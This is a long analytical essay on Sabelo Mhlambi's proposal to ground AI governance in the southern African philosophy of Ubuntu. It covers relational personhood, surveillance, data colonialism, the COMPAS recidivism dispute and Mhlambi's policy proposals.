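# Sabelo Mhlambi's Ubuntu framework for governing artificial intelligence

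## Mhlambi's paper and the idea of personhood through others

Ubuntu is a southern African moral philosophy in which a person becomes a person through relations with other people. In July 2020 the computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi proposed it as a basis for governing artificial intelligence (AI) in *From Rationality to Relationality*, a discussion paper for Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. Few people working on AI ethics then drew on African principles. Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, wrote in the foreword to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* that most initiatives in the field were Western in focus.

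Mhlambi founded Bhala, a start-up that develops software for African languages, according to the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's internet research institute. He also founded Bantucracy, a technology and policy company concerned with Ubuntu ethics. From 2018 to 2020, he held a fellowship in technology and human rights at the Carr Center.

The paper concentrates on automated decision-making systems, software that makes or recommends decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or a longer sentence. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), a short notice of the paper, Mhlambi set out to show that the harms of these systems are in essence violations of relational personhood. Relational personhood is the idea that people become and remain persons through their relations with others, rather than each having personhood alone. His argument therefore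 depends on what a person is, and the paper opens with that question.

### Why Mhlambi rejects reason as the mark of a person

Mhlambi attributes to Western philosophy the view that the capacity to reason is what makes someone a person. In the paper's opening passage, reproduced in The Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality*, he writes that AI developed out of this view, which "has always been marked by contradictions, exclusions, and inequality". In a February 2021 interview, BU Today's *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?*, he explained that European thinkers used the figure of the rational European to deny that Africans and indigenous peoples could reason, and so to justify ruling them. The United States kept slaves while proclaiming liberty, and free markets in the West drew on forced markets in Africa and Asia. Software that learns from the records of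 such a society copies its rankings of people, and people overlook this because they assume machines are rational. Mhlambi's more philosophical objection is that nobody reasons well while considering only themselves. "Rationality is thus a product of relationality," he writes early in the paper, as quoted in Accel AI's *Introduction to Ubuntu Collectivism Theory Applied to AI Ethics* (2022), a blog post that cites the paper page by page.

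The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because a defender of the old standard can answer that Africans could reason all along and the colonisers misapplied it. Mhlambi himself said something close to this to BU Today. The claim that reason grows out of relations is harder to dismiss, because people do learn to speak, argue and weigh evidence from one another. But someone could accept this account of where reason comes from and still hold that reason, once acquired, is what makes someone a person. To replace the standard, Mhlambi needs to explain what else could make someone a person.

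### How a person becomes a person

Mhlambi starts with the two parts of the word "ubuntu". Connor Wright's digest of the paper, *Research summary* (2020), quotes him as saying that "ubu" indicates "a state of being and becoming", and that "ntu" evokes continuously being or becoming a person. Accel AI gives the rest of the second definition, in which this becoming is directed "towards cosmic unity and creative purpose". Mhlambi told BU Today that the two parts together literally mean "becoming a person", so on this account personhood is something people do over time.

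The maxim "umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu" means that a person is a person through other persons. Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association, derives the word ubuntu from this saying and renders its spirit as "We are, therefore I am". Mhlambi takes the maxim as both a fact about upbringing, since no infant survives or learns to talk without other people, and a moral claim that how someone treats others decides how far that someone has become a person. Only the moral claim offers guidance on how to act.

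Two proverbs in the paper, both relayed by Accel AI, apply the idea to everyday conduct. One is a reproach to a man who walks past neighbours building a hut without stopping to tie a single knot. He has injured nobody and taken nothing, so Ubuntu evidently requires more than leaving others alone. The other has the same form as the maxim: a chief is a chief through the people. Mhlambi takes this to mean that leaders hold power by the consent of those they govern.

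Personhood therefore comes in degrees. In Wright's summary, an incomplete person becomes complete by serving the community, and stays complete only as long as they remain committed to doing so. In the Western view Mhlambi describes, by contrast, reason is a quality that a being simply has. Wright reports that people remain free to act well or badly even though their personhood depends on others. Without that freedom, it would make little sense to say that some people are more complete than others.

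The individual still matters within the group. Accel AI's *Comparative analysis*, a second post on the paper, lists what Mhlambi expects of each person: do their part for the public good, affirm everyone's dignity and repair breaks in harmony, and help create conditions in which everyone can thrive. Mhlambi places Ubuntu between Western individualism and Eastern communism and presents it as a way to avoid the worst of both.

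Mhlambi measures conduct against three interdependent pillars: social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Harmony came first in his public statements. In a 2019 talk to a world congress of librarians, reported in the Berkman Klein Center's *Ethical Implications of AI and Ubuntu as an Intervention* (2019), he said that people must cooperate "to create and maintain social harmony". The other two pillars matter because a community can be harmonious and still unjust. If the pillars depend on one another, a society that humiliates some of its members to achieve progress, or silences them to keep the peace, has presumably made no progress in Mhlambi's sense.

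Speakers of the language say "akala ubuntu", meaning that he or she lacks Ubuntu, about someone who is selfish, distant or unhelpful. "Akumuntu lowo", which means "that is not a person", is far harsher. According to Wright, it applies to those who commit crimes against one or more of the pillars, and he gives the example of algorithmic bias that marginalizes certain communities. The offender is still biologically human but has lost the state of personhood, which Wright says can be regained.

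### What protects someone who is "not a person"

Human rights exist largely to protect people whom their neighbours despise, such as prisoners, heretics and families driven out of their villages. If such people have ceased to be persons, it is hard to see what forbids the community from treating them as it likes. The community also judges cases in which it has an interest. A villager who exposes a corrupt chief disturbs social harmony, at least for a while, and the chief's friends will quickly point this out.

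Mhlambi's own account of history strengthens the objection. In it, Europeans denied Africans full standing on the ground that Africans failed a test of reason. A majority could use a test of good relations in the same way, simply by declaring that some minority keeps to itself or does not care for others as decent people do. This danger matters in practice for AI governance, because some of the software Mhlambi worries about recommends sentences for people convicted of crimes, and they are the most likely to be told "akumuntu lowo".

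The best reply is that "person" has two uses here. It can be a term of praise, as when someone says of a generous neighbour, "now there is a human being". It can also mean anyone whom others may not degrade. A community that says "akumuntu lowo" withdraws the praise and expresses blame, but it can do both without withdrawing the protection against degradation. Wright's remark that the offender remains biologically human does not establish this by itself, because no duty follows from a biological fact without a further principle.

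The philosopher Thaddeus Metz offers such a principle in a 2011 article in the *African Human Rights Law Journal*, where he builds a moral theory from Ubuntu that is meant to ground human rights and leave room for individual liberty. Kant based the special worth of persons on autonomy, the ability to govern oneself. In a passage quoted in *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Metz bases it instead on "the capacity to relate to others in a communal way". People keep this capacity even when they misuse it. A murderer who has ruined every relationship could still have lived with others in a friendly way, which explains why the murderer is to blame for not doing better and yet still has dignity.

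Several of Mhlambi's statements fit this reply better than the harsh reading. "Personhood must be extended to all human beings," he writes in a line that Accel AI quotes. Taken literally, that contradicts "akumuntu lowo", because no one can forfeit what belongs to every human being. The contradiction goes away once we distinguish the two uses of "person". Dignity is also one of his pillars, so a community that degrades an offender commits the kind of wrong it is punishing. In a May 2020 interview excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), he asked developers to attend to "the dignity of all people affected by the AI being built", and made no exception for people with a bad record. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020), he also used the interview to praise restorative justice, in which offenders make amends to those they have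 harmed, because it strengthens the community in the long run. This reason makes sense only if the offender still counts as someone worth bringing back into the community.

Metz's version of Ubuntu can meet the objection, but it resembles the Western view more than Mhlambi's contrast between rationality and relationality would suggest, because a capacity belongs to an individual even when it is a capacity for relations. Both views base worth on an ability, and both have trouble with human beings who barely have it, for instance after severe brain damage. An Ubuntu thinker might say that such people remain persons through the care that others give them, but this doesn't account for patients for whom nobody cares. A framework meant to protect marginalised people would do better to state that dignity is unconditional and to keep "akumuntu lowo" for moral criticism.

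### Whether a machine could be a person

If reason does not make a person, then a machine does not become one by reasoning well, though it might by serving a community. Wright concludes in his summary that people should consider an AI's claim to personhood "in terms of its service to the community", and that an AI that harms the community could itself become "akumuntu lowo", still a working machine but no longer a person. It would lose that standing, for example, through surveillance that destroys privacy or analysis that reduces people to data points.

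This is probably not Mhlambi's own position. He does raise the subject in the paper's first lines, which mention the quest for "an artificial or mechanical personhood". But Wright, who gives page numbers for the meanings of "ubu" and "ntu", gives none for his statements about machines. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute included his summary in its October 2020 report, where it says that its pieces mix summary with "insights from the research staff". The institute lists Wright among its researchers. Mhlambi's own statements mostly concern people. The line about extending personhood refers to all human beings. When he spoke to BU Today about obligations, he assigned them to technology companies, which he said have "an indispensable duty to the community". Unless a passage in the paper shows otherwise, the service test is best credited to Wright.

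The question of authorship matters in practice. Suppose a lender's software turns down applicants from poor districts. On Wright's reading, one could say that the software has lost its personhood and consider the matter settled. On Mhlambi's, the people who commissioned, trained and sold the software have failed their neighbours and must answer for it. Service also seems too easy a test of personhood, since a village pump serves the community every day and nobody takes it for a person. The pump cannot feel a reproach, make amends or choose to stop and help with somebody's hut.

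An opposing reading denies machines personhood because they lack ntu. Dorine van Norren's *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu* (2020) examines international AI guidelines from an Ubuntu standpoint. According to a digest by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, she contrasts ntu with Descartes's "I think therefore I am". A machine that thinks, or appears to, meets at most Descartes's condition. If ntu means a being that is always becoming, with a direction towards unity with everything else, a program that a company trains, sells and replaces is a poor candidate. A list in Global Dialogue of what makes up a human being, umuntu, also supports this reading. It includes body, breath, soul, vitality, heart, intellect, language and ubuntu itself, and of these a chatbot has language and perhaps something like intellect.

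That does not quite close the question, because Ubuntu has never confined its relations to living human beings. Unifier Dyer (2024), in *Ubuntu and the More-Than-Human*, draws attention to the ties it recognises between the living, the ancestors and the unborn. *Culture in the Code* (2026) mentions Indigenous American relational traditions that go further and count animals and plants as persons. In *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, the philosopher C. S. Wareham examines an African account that seems at first to rule out AI persons, and argues that its apparent focus on humans does not settle the matter. Still, ancestors and the unborn belong to a line of descent that includes the living, and a defender of machine personhood would have to explain what connects a program to a community in a comparable way. Under Metz's principle, they would have to show that the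 machine can really take part in communal relations, not just imitate them convincingly.

Rennie Naidoo (2026), of the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, begins *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa* with imitation. He writes about chatbots that companies present as conversation partners able to listen, respond and even console. He argues that these machines "simulate but do not share in human social life", and asks what happens to a relational conception of personhood when they mediate many everyday exchanges. His question applies whether or not machines can be persons, because it concerns the people who use them. If people become persons through one another, an hour spent being consoled by a chatbot, which cannot be a neighbour, may take time away from that process. It may also help, if it steadies a lonely person enough to go out and see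 somebody. Finding out which happens more often would require evidence about how people live with these programs, which Ubuntu alone cannot provide.

The burden will probably fall unevenly. According to an article in ITWeb, a South African technology publication, customers with money and connections who try to get past an automated service to a human being often succeed, while the rest stay with the machine. The article calls this an inequality "of presence".

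## How Mhlambi explains the harms of AI as damage to relations

Mhlambi's central claim is that the grave harms of AI violate relational personhood. A much milder example of a damaged relation is that of customers who cannot get past an automated service to the people who run it. His claim extends to what the Berkman Klein Center calls Ubuntu's "relational model of the universe", which is partly religious. In a passage of the paper reproduced by Sustainable Brands, a business website, he writes that humans and all forces derive from Umvelinqangi, "the ultimate reality", and that accepting another person is a way of revering it. Readers who do not share this belief can still follow his diagnosis, because it mostly concerns relations that anyone can observe, such as those between a lender and an applicant or between the police and the people on a street.

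On a more familiar account, a system harms people when it leaves them worse off, for instance by denying them a loan. Mhlambi can accept this, because he is explaining why the loss is a wrong. His explanation suits some cases better than others. Suppose a bank's software misreads a date of birth and refuses someone credit. If a clerk corrects the error the same afternoon, "violation of personhood" is far too strong a term for the bank's mistake. The term begins to fit if nobody at the bank will take responsibility for the refusal, or if the software keeps refusing people from one district.

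Mhlambi thinks AI encourages people to evade responsibility. In *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022), an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, he attributes AI's power to its scale, its automation and a widespread belief that it gives the rational answer. He compares it to the Greek oracles and to the religious claims Europeans used to justify conquest. An employer or lender can point to the system as the reason for a decision, which he says "almost frees us from responsibility".

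The paper makes five criticisms of AI. Developers exclude marginalised communities from the design of systems that will be used to judge them. The systems are biased. Their makers overlook how people are interconnected, and so treat a decision about one person as if it affected nobody else. Companies turn people's digital selves, the records of what they do and say online, into commodities. The industry centralises resources and power. Critics who never mention Ubuntu have made most of these points too. The criticism about interconnection comes most directly from relational personhood, and Mhlambi's contribution is largely to use it to explain the others.

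### Surveillance

Surveillance capitalism, a term the scholar Shoshana Zuboff made famous in a 2019 book, is a business model in which companies record people's behaviour to predict and influence it for profit. For example, a company logs what someone reads and buys, estimates what they will do next, and sells advertisers the chance to change it. According to Wright, this takes away human dignity by eradicating privacy.

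An argument from privacy is slightly awkward for an Ubuntu thinker. Van Norren's *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* (2022) presents Ubuntu as favouring openness within the group over individual privacy, while wanting stronger privacy for the group itself. People in a small village know a great deal about one another, and nobody thinks they lose their dignity by it. Surveillance by a company is probably different because the knowledge runs only one way. A company can know a great deal about millions of people who know almost nothing about it, and can use that knowledge without explaining itself to any of them, whereas a neighbour who repeats a confidence has to face the person concerned. Mhlambi's case against surveillance is stronger if it rests on this one-sidedness than on privacy alone.

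Predictive policing is the other example in Wright's digest. Police forces use software to forecast who will commit crimes or where, and Wright objects that it separates people from their community, which weakens both. This objection fits forecasts about individuals well enough, but *Algorithms, policing, and race* by Ugwudike explains that police also use algorithms to forecast the location of crime and decide where to send officers. These forecasts treat everyone in a neighbourhood alike, which is nearly the opposite fault.

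The damage then falls on the relation between residents and the police. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a predictive policing program on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested similar drug use in both groups. Officers record more offences in areas they patrol more heavily, and the new records can raise the next forecast for those areas. Residents have good reason to stop trusting the police, which harms social harmony as well as dignity.

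Mhlambi thinks the danger extends beyond marginalised groups. Citing the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe, he told Stanford HAI that colonial injustices are a prototype for later oppression everywhere. His example is fingerprinting, which he says originated in South Africa for the surveillance of Black people and eventually led to eugenics. This chronology is wrong, because the British official William Herschel was experimenting with prints in Bengal from 1858, and Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, before he published his book on fingerprints. But Bengal was also a colony, and South African governments did use fingerprints to control Black workers, so the error barely weakens his general point.

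### Data extraction and colonial markets

Data colonialism is the claim that taking data from people and communities for others' profit continues the pattern of colonial extraction. The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias developed the idea in 2019. It shares with surveillance capitalism a concern about "the continuous extraction of economic value from human life through data" (Couldry and Mejias, 2022). Unlike Zuboff, they place this extraction within the centuries-old relationship between colonialism and capitalism. Someone who sees surveillance capitalism as a recent corruption of business might hope to restore what came before it, but Couldry and Mejias see what came before as part of the problem.

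Mhlambi's paper compares companies today to colonisers in their search for markets. In Wright's account of the paper, the industrial revolution drove Britain to look for new markets, and the surplus of data from the technological revolution has driven companies to do the same. Companies now justify themselves in the name of computing, as colonisers did in the name of progress. The comparison is loose, because British manufacturers had goods to sell, while an AI company looking for data wants raw material.

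Mhlambi gives a better version in his 2022 interview. After independence, foreign companies kept extracting resources from African countries and selling finished goods back to them, which kept Africans out of the stage that creates most of the value. Companies can do the same with data. A foreign firm might collect the phone records of people in Harare, train a credit-scoring system on them in California, and sell the scores to banks in Harare. Wright (2022), in *HAI Weekly Seminar Series*, reports Mhlambi's complaint that such companies take more than they give. This damages the relation between the company and the community that supplies its data. It is mainly a breach of social progress, because the community helps make something valuable and ends up as a customer for it.

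Data collection differs from colonial extraction in two ways. First, a country loses the copper that is taken from it, but people still have their phone records after a company copies them. Second, colonial governments used force, while companies don't force people to install apps. In southern Africa, colonial governments levied hut taxes in cash, which pushed families who had lived by farming into wage labour. Mhlambi would answer the second point by citing dependence. Stanford HAI reports his view that a few companies control so much of the infrastructure that people can hardly determine their own futures. That control is a serious form of power, but it is milder than conquest, and the word "colonialism" tends to hide the difference.

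The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane addresses the point about force more directly. In *Algorithmic Colonisation of Africa* (The Elephant, 2020), she writes that governments usually led the old colonialism and corporate monopolies lead the digital one, both in pursuit of wealth. She also draws on Zuboff's account of conquest in three phases, in which the invaders invent a legal justification, declare a claim to the territory and then build institutions that make the claim look normal. Terms of service that few users read could count as the legal justification, though a company would reply that its users agreed to them.

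### Why individual consent is not enough

This reply assumes that the data concern only the user who agreed. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes the dominant model of data governance, which treats privacy as a person's right to control access to their own data and consent as a single transaction that makes collection legitimate. Ubuntu and other relational approaches challenge the idea that individuals can fully exercise such rights alone.

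Genetic data are the clearest example. In 2018, California police identified a man they suspected of a long series of murders and rapes by comparing DNA from a crime scene with a public genealogy database. He had not uploaded his own DNA, but distant relatives had uploaded theirs. The same method works on anyone with a cousin in the database. Similarly, a test that reveals an inherited disease in one woman also provides information about her sister's risk, which the sister may have preferred not to know.

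Relatives and friends also appear in address books and photographs. Groups are harder to protect, because a company can learn about people who gave it no data. Suppose 1,000 residents of a township let a lender study their phone records, and the lender finds that residents of certain streets repay late. It can then charge a woman on one of those streets more, even if she refused to take part. Her refusal kept her records private but didn't affect the price. If most applicants agree, the lender may even treat refusal as a bad sign.

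Mhlambi returned to choice in *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023), an article he wrote with the philosopher Simona Tiribelli. They argue that the principle of autonomy in current AI ethics misses many ways of violating people's autonomy, as well as harms rooted in colonisation. They propose relational autonomy, the view that social relations form and sustain a person's capacity to choose, or damage it. For example, someone who needs a particular app to get paid has little real choice about its terms, however clearly the company explains them.

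Individual consent still matters. A person may object to giving up a DNA sample even if every relative is in favour. Group permission also raises the question of who speaks for the group, and a chief or a committee can sell members' data for as little as any member would. Consent protects the person who gives it from some wrongs, but it cannot authorise a use that harms other people.

### Bias and the prediction of reoffending

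When BU Today asked Mhlambi which inequalities AI makes worse, his first example was sentencing software, which he said inaccurately rates African Americans as more likely to reoffend than white people. He also mentioned CV-rating systems that score women and Black applicants lower, and credit scoring with a similar bias. The hiring and credit systems damage the relation between an institution and the people who depend on its judgement. They violate human dignity by ranking people according to what others did to their group, and they hinder social progress by passing an old disadvantage on to the next generation.

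The best-known dispute about such software concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used in decisions on bail and sentencing. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Their published figures, which count medium and high scores as "higher risk", are as follows.

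| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Higher-risk label among those with no new arrest | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Low-risk label among those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| New arrest among those with a higher-risk label | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest, 805 had received the higher-risk label, compared with 349 of 1,488 such white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because Black defendants received false alarms at almost double the rate. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, emphasized instead that a higher-risk label meant about the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race, which is roughly what the last row shows.

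Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), explained why both could be right about the numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group with a new arrest, *PPV* the share of higher-risk labels that prove correct, and *FNR* the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had labelled low risk. The false-alarm rate then has to be

*FPR* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*) / *PPV* × (1 − *FNR*).

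For Black defendants this gives a false alarm rate of roughly 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45 per cent, and for white defendants 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23 per cent. A tool that makes mistakes cannot equalise all the other quantities if *p* differs between groups. To bring false alarms among Black defendants down to the white rate while keeping its labels as reliable, COMPAS would have had to miss about 62 per cent of the Black defendants with a new arrest.

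Julia Dressel and Hany Farid later found, in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), that COMPAS was no more accurate than people without legal training who read a short description of each defendant. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate. Matias Barenstein, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its data. The figures in the first and last rows of the table are therefore too high, but his correction hardly changes the false-alarm rates.

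Mhlambi's own explanation, that biased judges had decided the earlier sentences, does not quite fit COMPAS, which forecasts arrests, so the bias would enter mainly through the police. A more careful explanation starts from a remark in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of his 2020 interview, that AI as people now build it looks for "some ground truth". Here the ground truth is a new arrest, which depends on where officers patrol as well as on who breaks the law. If police stop people in one district twice as often as in another, equally law-abiding residents of the two will have different records. A tool could pass every statistical test against those records and still use the extra policing as evidence about the defendants.

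His analysis would also reveal problems that the table doesn't show. The score describes only the defendant, although detention can deprive a household of income and an employer of a worker. The people most likely to receive a score had little say in whether the county should buy forecasts. However, the public can hold the county to a number from a statistical test, and Mhlambi's analysis provides no similar standard. It gives a judge who must decide on bail today a reason to distrust the score, but it doesn't help the judge decide which kind of error to risk.

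### Who chooses what to build

Mhlambi told Stanford HAI that if western-educated engineers have most of the skill and Silicon Valley investors have most of the capital, their views determine which AI systems the rest of the world gets. In the seminar that Wright reports, he added that big corporations design solutions where they are and expect them to work everywhere. He called the result corporate neo-colonialism, drawing on the argument by Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, that his country had won political but not economic independence.

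The damaged relation is between decision-makers and the people their decisions affect. If a chief is a chief through the people, a company that shapes life in a country where it answers to nobody lacks the relation that would justify its power. Social progress suffers because engineers and investors may never take up the problems that matter to poorer communities.

Concentration cannot be the only problem, since a few laboratories also make most of the world's vaccines, and a clinic that receives them may be glad of it. The complaint must be that people have no say, and a local company can deny them a say as thoroughly as a foreign one. Mhlambi partly allows for this when he says that colonisation was "never about race or domination per se" but about capitalism, and that racism arose to justify the greed. Historians would dispute such a simple sequence. His account is also in tension with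 his point about engineers, because if profit decides what companies build, engineers from Accra or Bulawayo working for the same investors would probably build much the same things.

### Whether better data can repair the harm

Many developers accept that AI systems can be biased and regard this as a fault to fix. They have a good case, because an auditor can rerun software on the same file with one detail changed but cannot test a judge this way. Human judgment may also be worse, as Mhlambi's low opinion of past sentencing implies. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York bail records to simulate an algorithm's decisions. They estimated that it could jail up to 42 per cent fewer defendants with no increase in crime, and that it could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities.

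In medicine, too, repairs have worked in theory. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that selected American patients for extra care. The program used the cost of past treatment to measure illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

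In the 2022 interview, Mhlambi replies that "having more data doesn't solve anything", because even a large and very precise dataset is "a digital representation of society as it is". People with biases produce the data and decide what to collect and what to use it for.

Mhlambi is right that accuracy does not cure an unequal society. Even a perfect record of arrests in Broward County would show only who had been arrested. He is also right that improving a system does not settle whether anyone should have wanted it. American courts, for example, worry that defendants will miss their hearings. A court can buy software to predict who will, or it can send reminders. Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah found in *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (2020) that text messages cut missed appearances by about a fifth. More data would not have led the prediction tool's designers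 to reminders, because they were trying to predict missed hearings, not reduce them.

But the claim that more data "doesn't solve anything" is false. Mhlambi himself says only that the biases are difficult to remove, which allows that some can be removed. With a better measure of illness, the hospital program would have sent more sick people to a doctor, though the inequality outside the hospital would have stayed the same. Critics of COMPAS could show whom its errors harmed only because ProPublica had gathered thousands of records. In the same interview, Mhlambi praises Masakhane, a group of African researchers who develop language technology for "low-resourced" East African languages, which have little digital text to learn from. A shortage of data is a large part of the problem for speakers of these languages. Mhlambi puts his position better a few sentences later, when he says that "we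 must do more than collect more and better data".

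## What Mhlambi asks of designers, companies and governments

Mhlambi argues that better data is not enough, and that who builds AI and who gains from it must also change. He made an early attempt to explain how in a 2019 talk to the congress of the International Federation of Library Associations (IFLA). According to the Berkman Klein Center, he derived guidelines from Ubuntu for building tools that protect society, and argued that society needs such standards because AI is automating more of what people do. His 2020 paper makes eight proposals, which Accel AI lists, and he added others in interviews up to 2022. Designers could carry out some of these proposals right away, but others would require government action.

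### From personhood to duties

Four ideas connect Mhlambi's account of personhood with these demands: community, interdependence, solidarity and participation.

If people become persons through others, nobody who deals with a community is wholly outside it. Mhlambi applied this to technology companies in 2021, when he told BU Today that they "do not exist in isolation" and must put people first when they have to choose between people and profit. A company would break this duty if it kept selling a hiring tool it knew to be biased because a replacement would cost too much. The rule is more plausible as a limit, meaning that no amount of profit justifies degrading anyone. Taken literally, it would be too demanding, since almost any price above cost favours profit over somebody. A company cannot become a person in Mhlambi's sense, so the duty must fall on the people who run it.

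Interdependence widens the group whose interests a designer has to consider. A bank that tests its credit software only for its effects on applicants overlooks the families who live on the loans. Mhlambi's Ubuntu also includes relations with nature, and the first of the eight proposals is to address the harm that cloud computing does to the climate. Developers can help reduce this harm themselves. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics June 2020* (2020) summarises research by Henderson and colleagues, who sampled 100 papers from a leading machine-learning conference and found that none reported its carbon impact. Running the same experiment in Estonia could cause up to thirty times the emissions of running it in Quebec. On Mhlambi's account, a laboratory that knew this and ignored it would fail in a duty, even if nobody could trace an injury to the laboratory.

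Solidarity requires people to help as well as to refrain from harm, as the proverb about the neighbours' hut implies. In 2020 Mhlambi proposed funding technical training for the most disenfranchised. A year later he added that people should look at who receives venture capital, and that the benefits of AI must reach the most underserved. An investor who backs only graduates of the same few universities cheats no one but still falls short of solidarity. It is less clear who should pay for the training. It is also unclear how much is enough, since a large company has millions of possible neighbours and the man in the proverb had only one hut in front of him.

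The duty to let people participate follows from the proverb about the chief. If leaders need the consent of those they govern, so do people who build systems to judge others. In the 2020 paper, Mhlambi asks developers to involve the most disenfranchised from the start, and Accel AI concludes that corrections should continue through every stage of development and use. People who are involved early can question whether a court needs a sentencing tool at all, rather than only complain about the errors of a finished one. A company breaks this duty if it consults residents only after signing the contract, or if nothing they say could stop the project.

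A 1964 US law similarly required the "maximum feasible participation" of poor residents in local anti-poverty programmes. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on participatory AI that cites Mhlambi, also cites *Maximum Feasible Misunderstanding*, Daniel Patrick Moynihan's book about what followed. Moynihan argued that the government never settled what the phrase meant, and community groups and mayors were soon fighting over who controlled the money. Mhlambi's demand could fail in the same way unless someone decides in advance what participants have the power to refuse.

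Mhlambi accepts that participation takes time. In the May 2020 interview excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center, he said that a search for fairness and consensus is "always going to be slow", and added, "But that's fine." An employer waiting for software that ranks job applicants can keep reading CVs. Delay is less clearly acceptable when the software detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays and the district has no radiologist, because waiting harms patients. Those patients are also among the people affected, and they might reasonably want the software first and the full discussion later.

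### The Ubuntu internet

According to Wright, the paper ends by describing an Ubuntu internet. Five of the eight proposals concern data and online platforms, and they probably make up this description. The data behind automated decisions would serve the public good and be open to everyone, with protection for privacy. A community would own its data as intellectual property and could license it to a platform or withdraw it. Users would directly shape the recommendations they receive, and companies would fit those recommendations to agreed social ideals based on human dignity and social cohesion.

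A video service today might rank clips by their predicted watch time. On an Ubuntu internet, a viewer in Durban could set it to show more local news and fewer quarrels. The service would also stop promoting clips that stir up hatred of migrants, however many people would watch them.

Some of these proposals conflict. If anyone may download recordings of isiZulu speakers, a foreign company can train a product on them, and the speakers cannot take the copies back. Okorie and Marivate (2024) explain in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright* that researchers on African languages already face this difficulty. They need open and representative data, but they also want communities to keep control of it. A community could share its recordings free of charge with local researchers and charge everyone else, though the data would then no longer be fully public.

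Users may also want what the agreed ideals rule out. The ideals could set limits within which users choose, but someone has to decide what those limits are. A government that set them in the name of cohesion could treat a video of police beating a protester as a threat. Because Mhlambi names dignity as well as cohesion, the protester could appeal to dignity, but would still need an independent body to hear the appeal.

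### Economic independence and the options Mhlambi leaves open

By 2022 Mhlambi was relying less on companies' sense of duty. He told Stanford HAI that the big monopolies "aren't responsible to anyone else besides themselves". In the seminar that Wright reports, he put economic independence first and cited the Zimbabwean leader Joshua Nkomo's remark that political freedom was incomplete without economic freedom. If companies answer to nobody, telling them to choose people over profit will achieve little until someone can make them do it.

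When Stanford HAI asked what people could do, Mhlambi replied mostly with questions. He asked whether they would change a few rules, break up the corporations, or change the whole economic system and its incentives, and whether Africa might even cut off big foreign corporations and build its own ecosystems. He endorsed none of these options. He claimed only that decolonising AI may require a variety of approaches, as the struggles for independence did, and that people should address the problems realistically and directly.

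An African parliament can change the rules for companies that operate in its country, but it cannot break up a company based in California. That would take American courts, and it might produce several companies that consult nobody. A government can cut off access to foreign services, but this would hurt shopkeepers who take orders through a foreign messaging app. China built large internet companies behind such barriers, but it had a single market of more than a billion people.

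Mhlambi is more definite about the practice he admires, that of Masakhane, an African language-research community that encourages local people to make finished products themselves and not wait for Google or Microsoft. It planned to launch a fund for local creators in 2022. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an early test of machine translation from English into five South African languages. Translations into isiZulu scored only 3.33 on BLEU, a scale of up to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. Poor and scarce data were largely to blame. The shortage has persisted. According to Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty*, less than one per cent of widely used training data reflects African linguistic contexts.

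Mhlambi also helped draft the Decolonial AI Manyfesto, which calls for historically marginalised groups to "decide and build their own dignified socio-technical futures". The spelling presumably refers to its idea that many worlds can exist in one. Mhlambi takes the same view in his seminar, where he says "my worldview is always incomplete" and sees no need for a universal system. But if every worldview is equally valid, so is one that ranks women below men. Mhlambi therefore needs at least one standard, human dignity, to hold everywhere.

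### Duties, economic rights and the rights of groups

Universal standards usually take the form of human rights, and the paper's subtitle presents Ubuntu as both an ethical and a human rights framework. The framework includes duties as well as rights. Some duties correspond to a right, as when an applicant's right to an explanation obliges the bank to give one. Ubuntu adds duties that no particular person has a right to demand, such as helping to train people who could not otherwise learn to program.

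This is closer to existing human rights law than Mhlambi's contrast with the West suggests. Article 29 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights already recognises duties to the community, because a personality can develop fully only within one. The 1981 African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights has a chapter on duties, and it gives peoples as well as individuals rights to development and to their natural resources. If such a right covered data, residents of a street that a lender had marked as risky could complain together, whether or not each had agreed to share any records.

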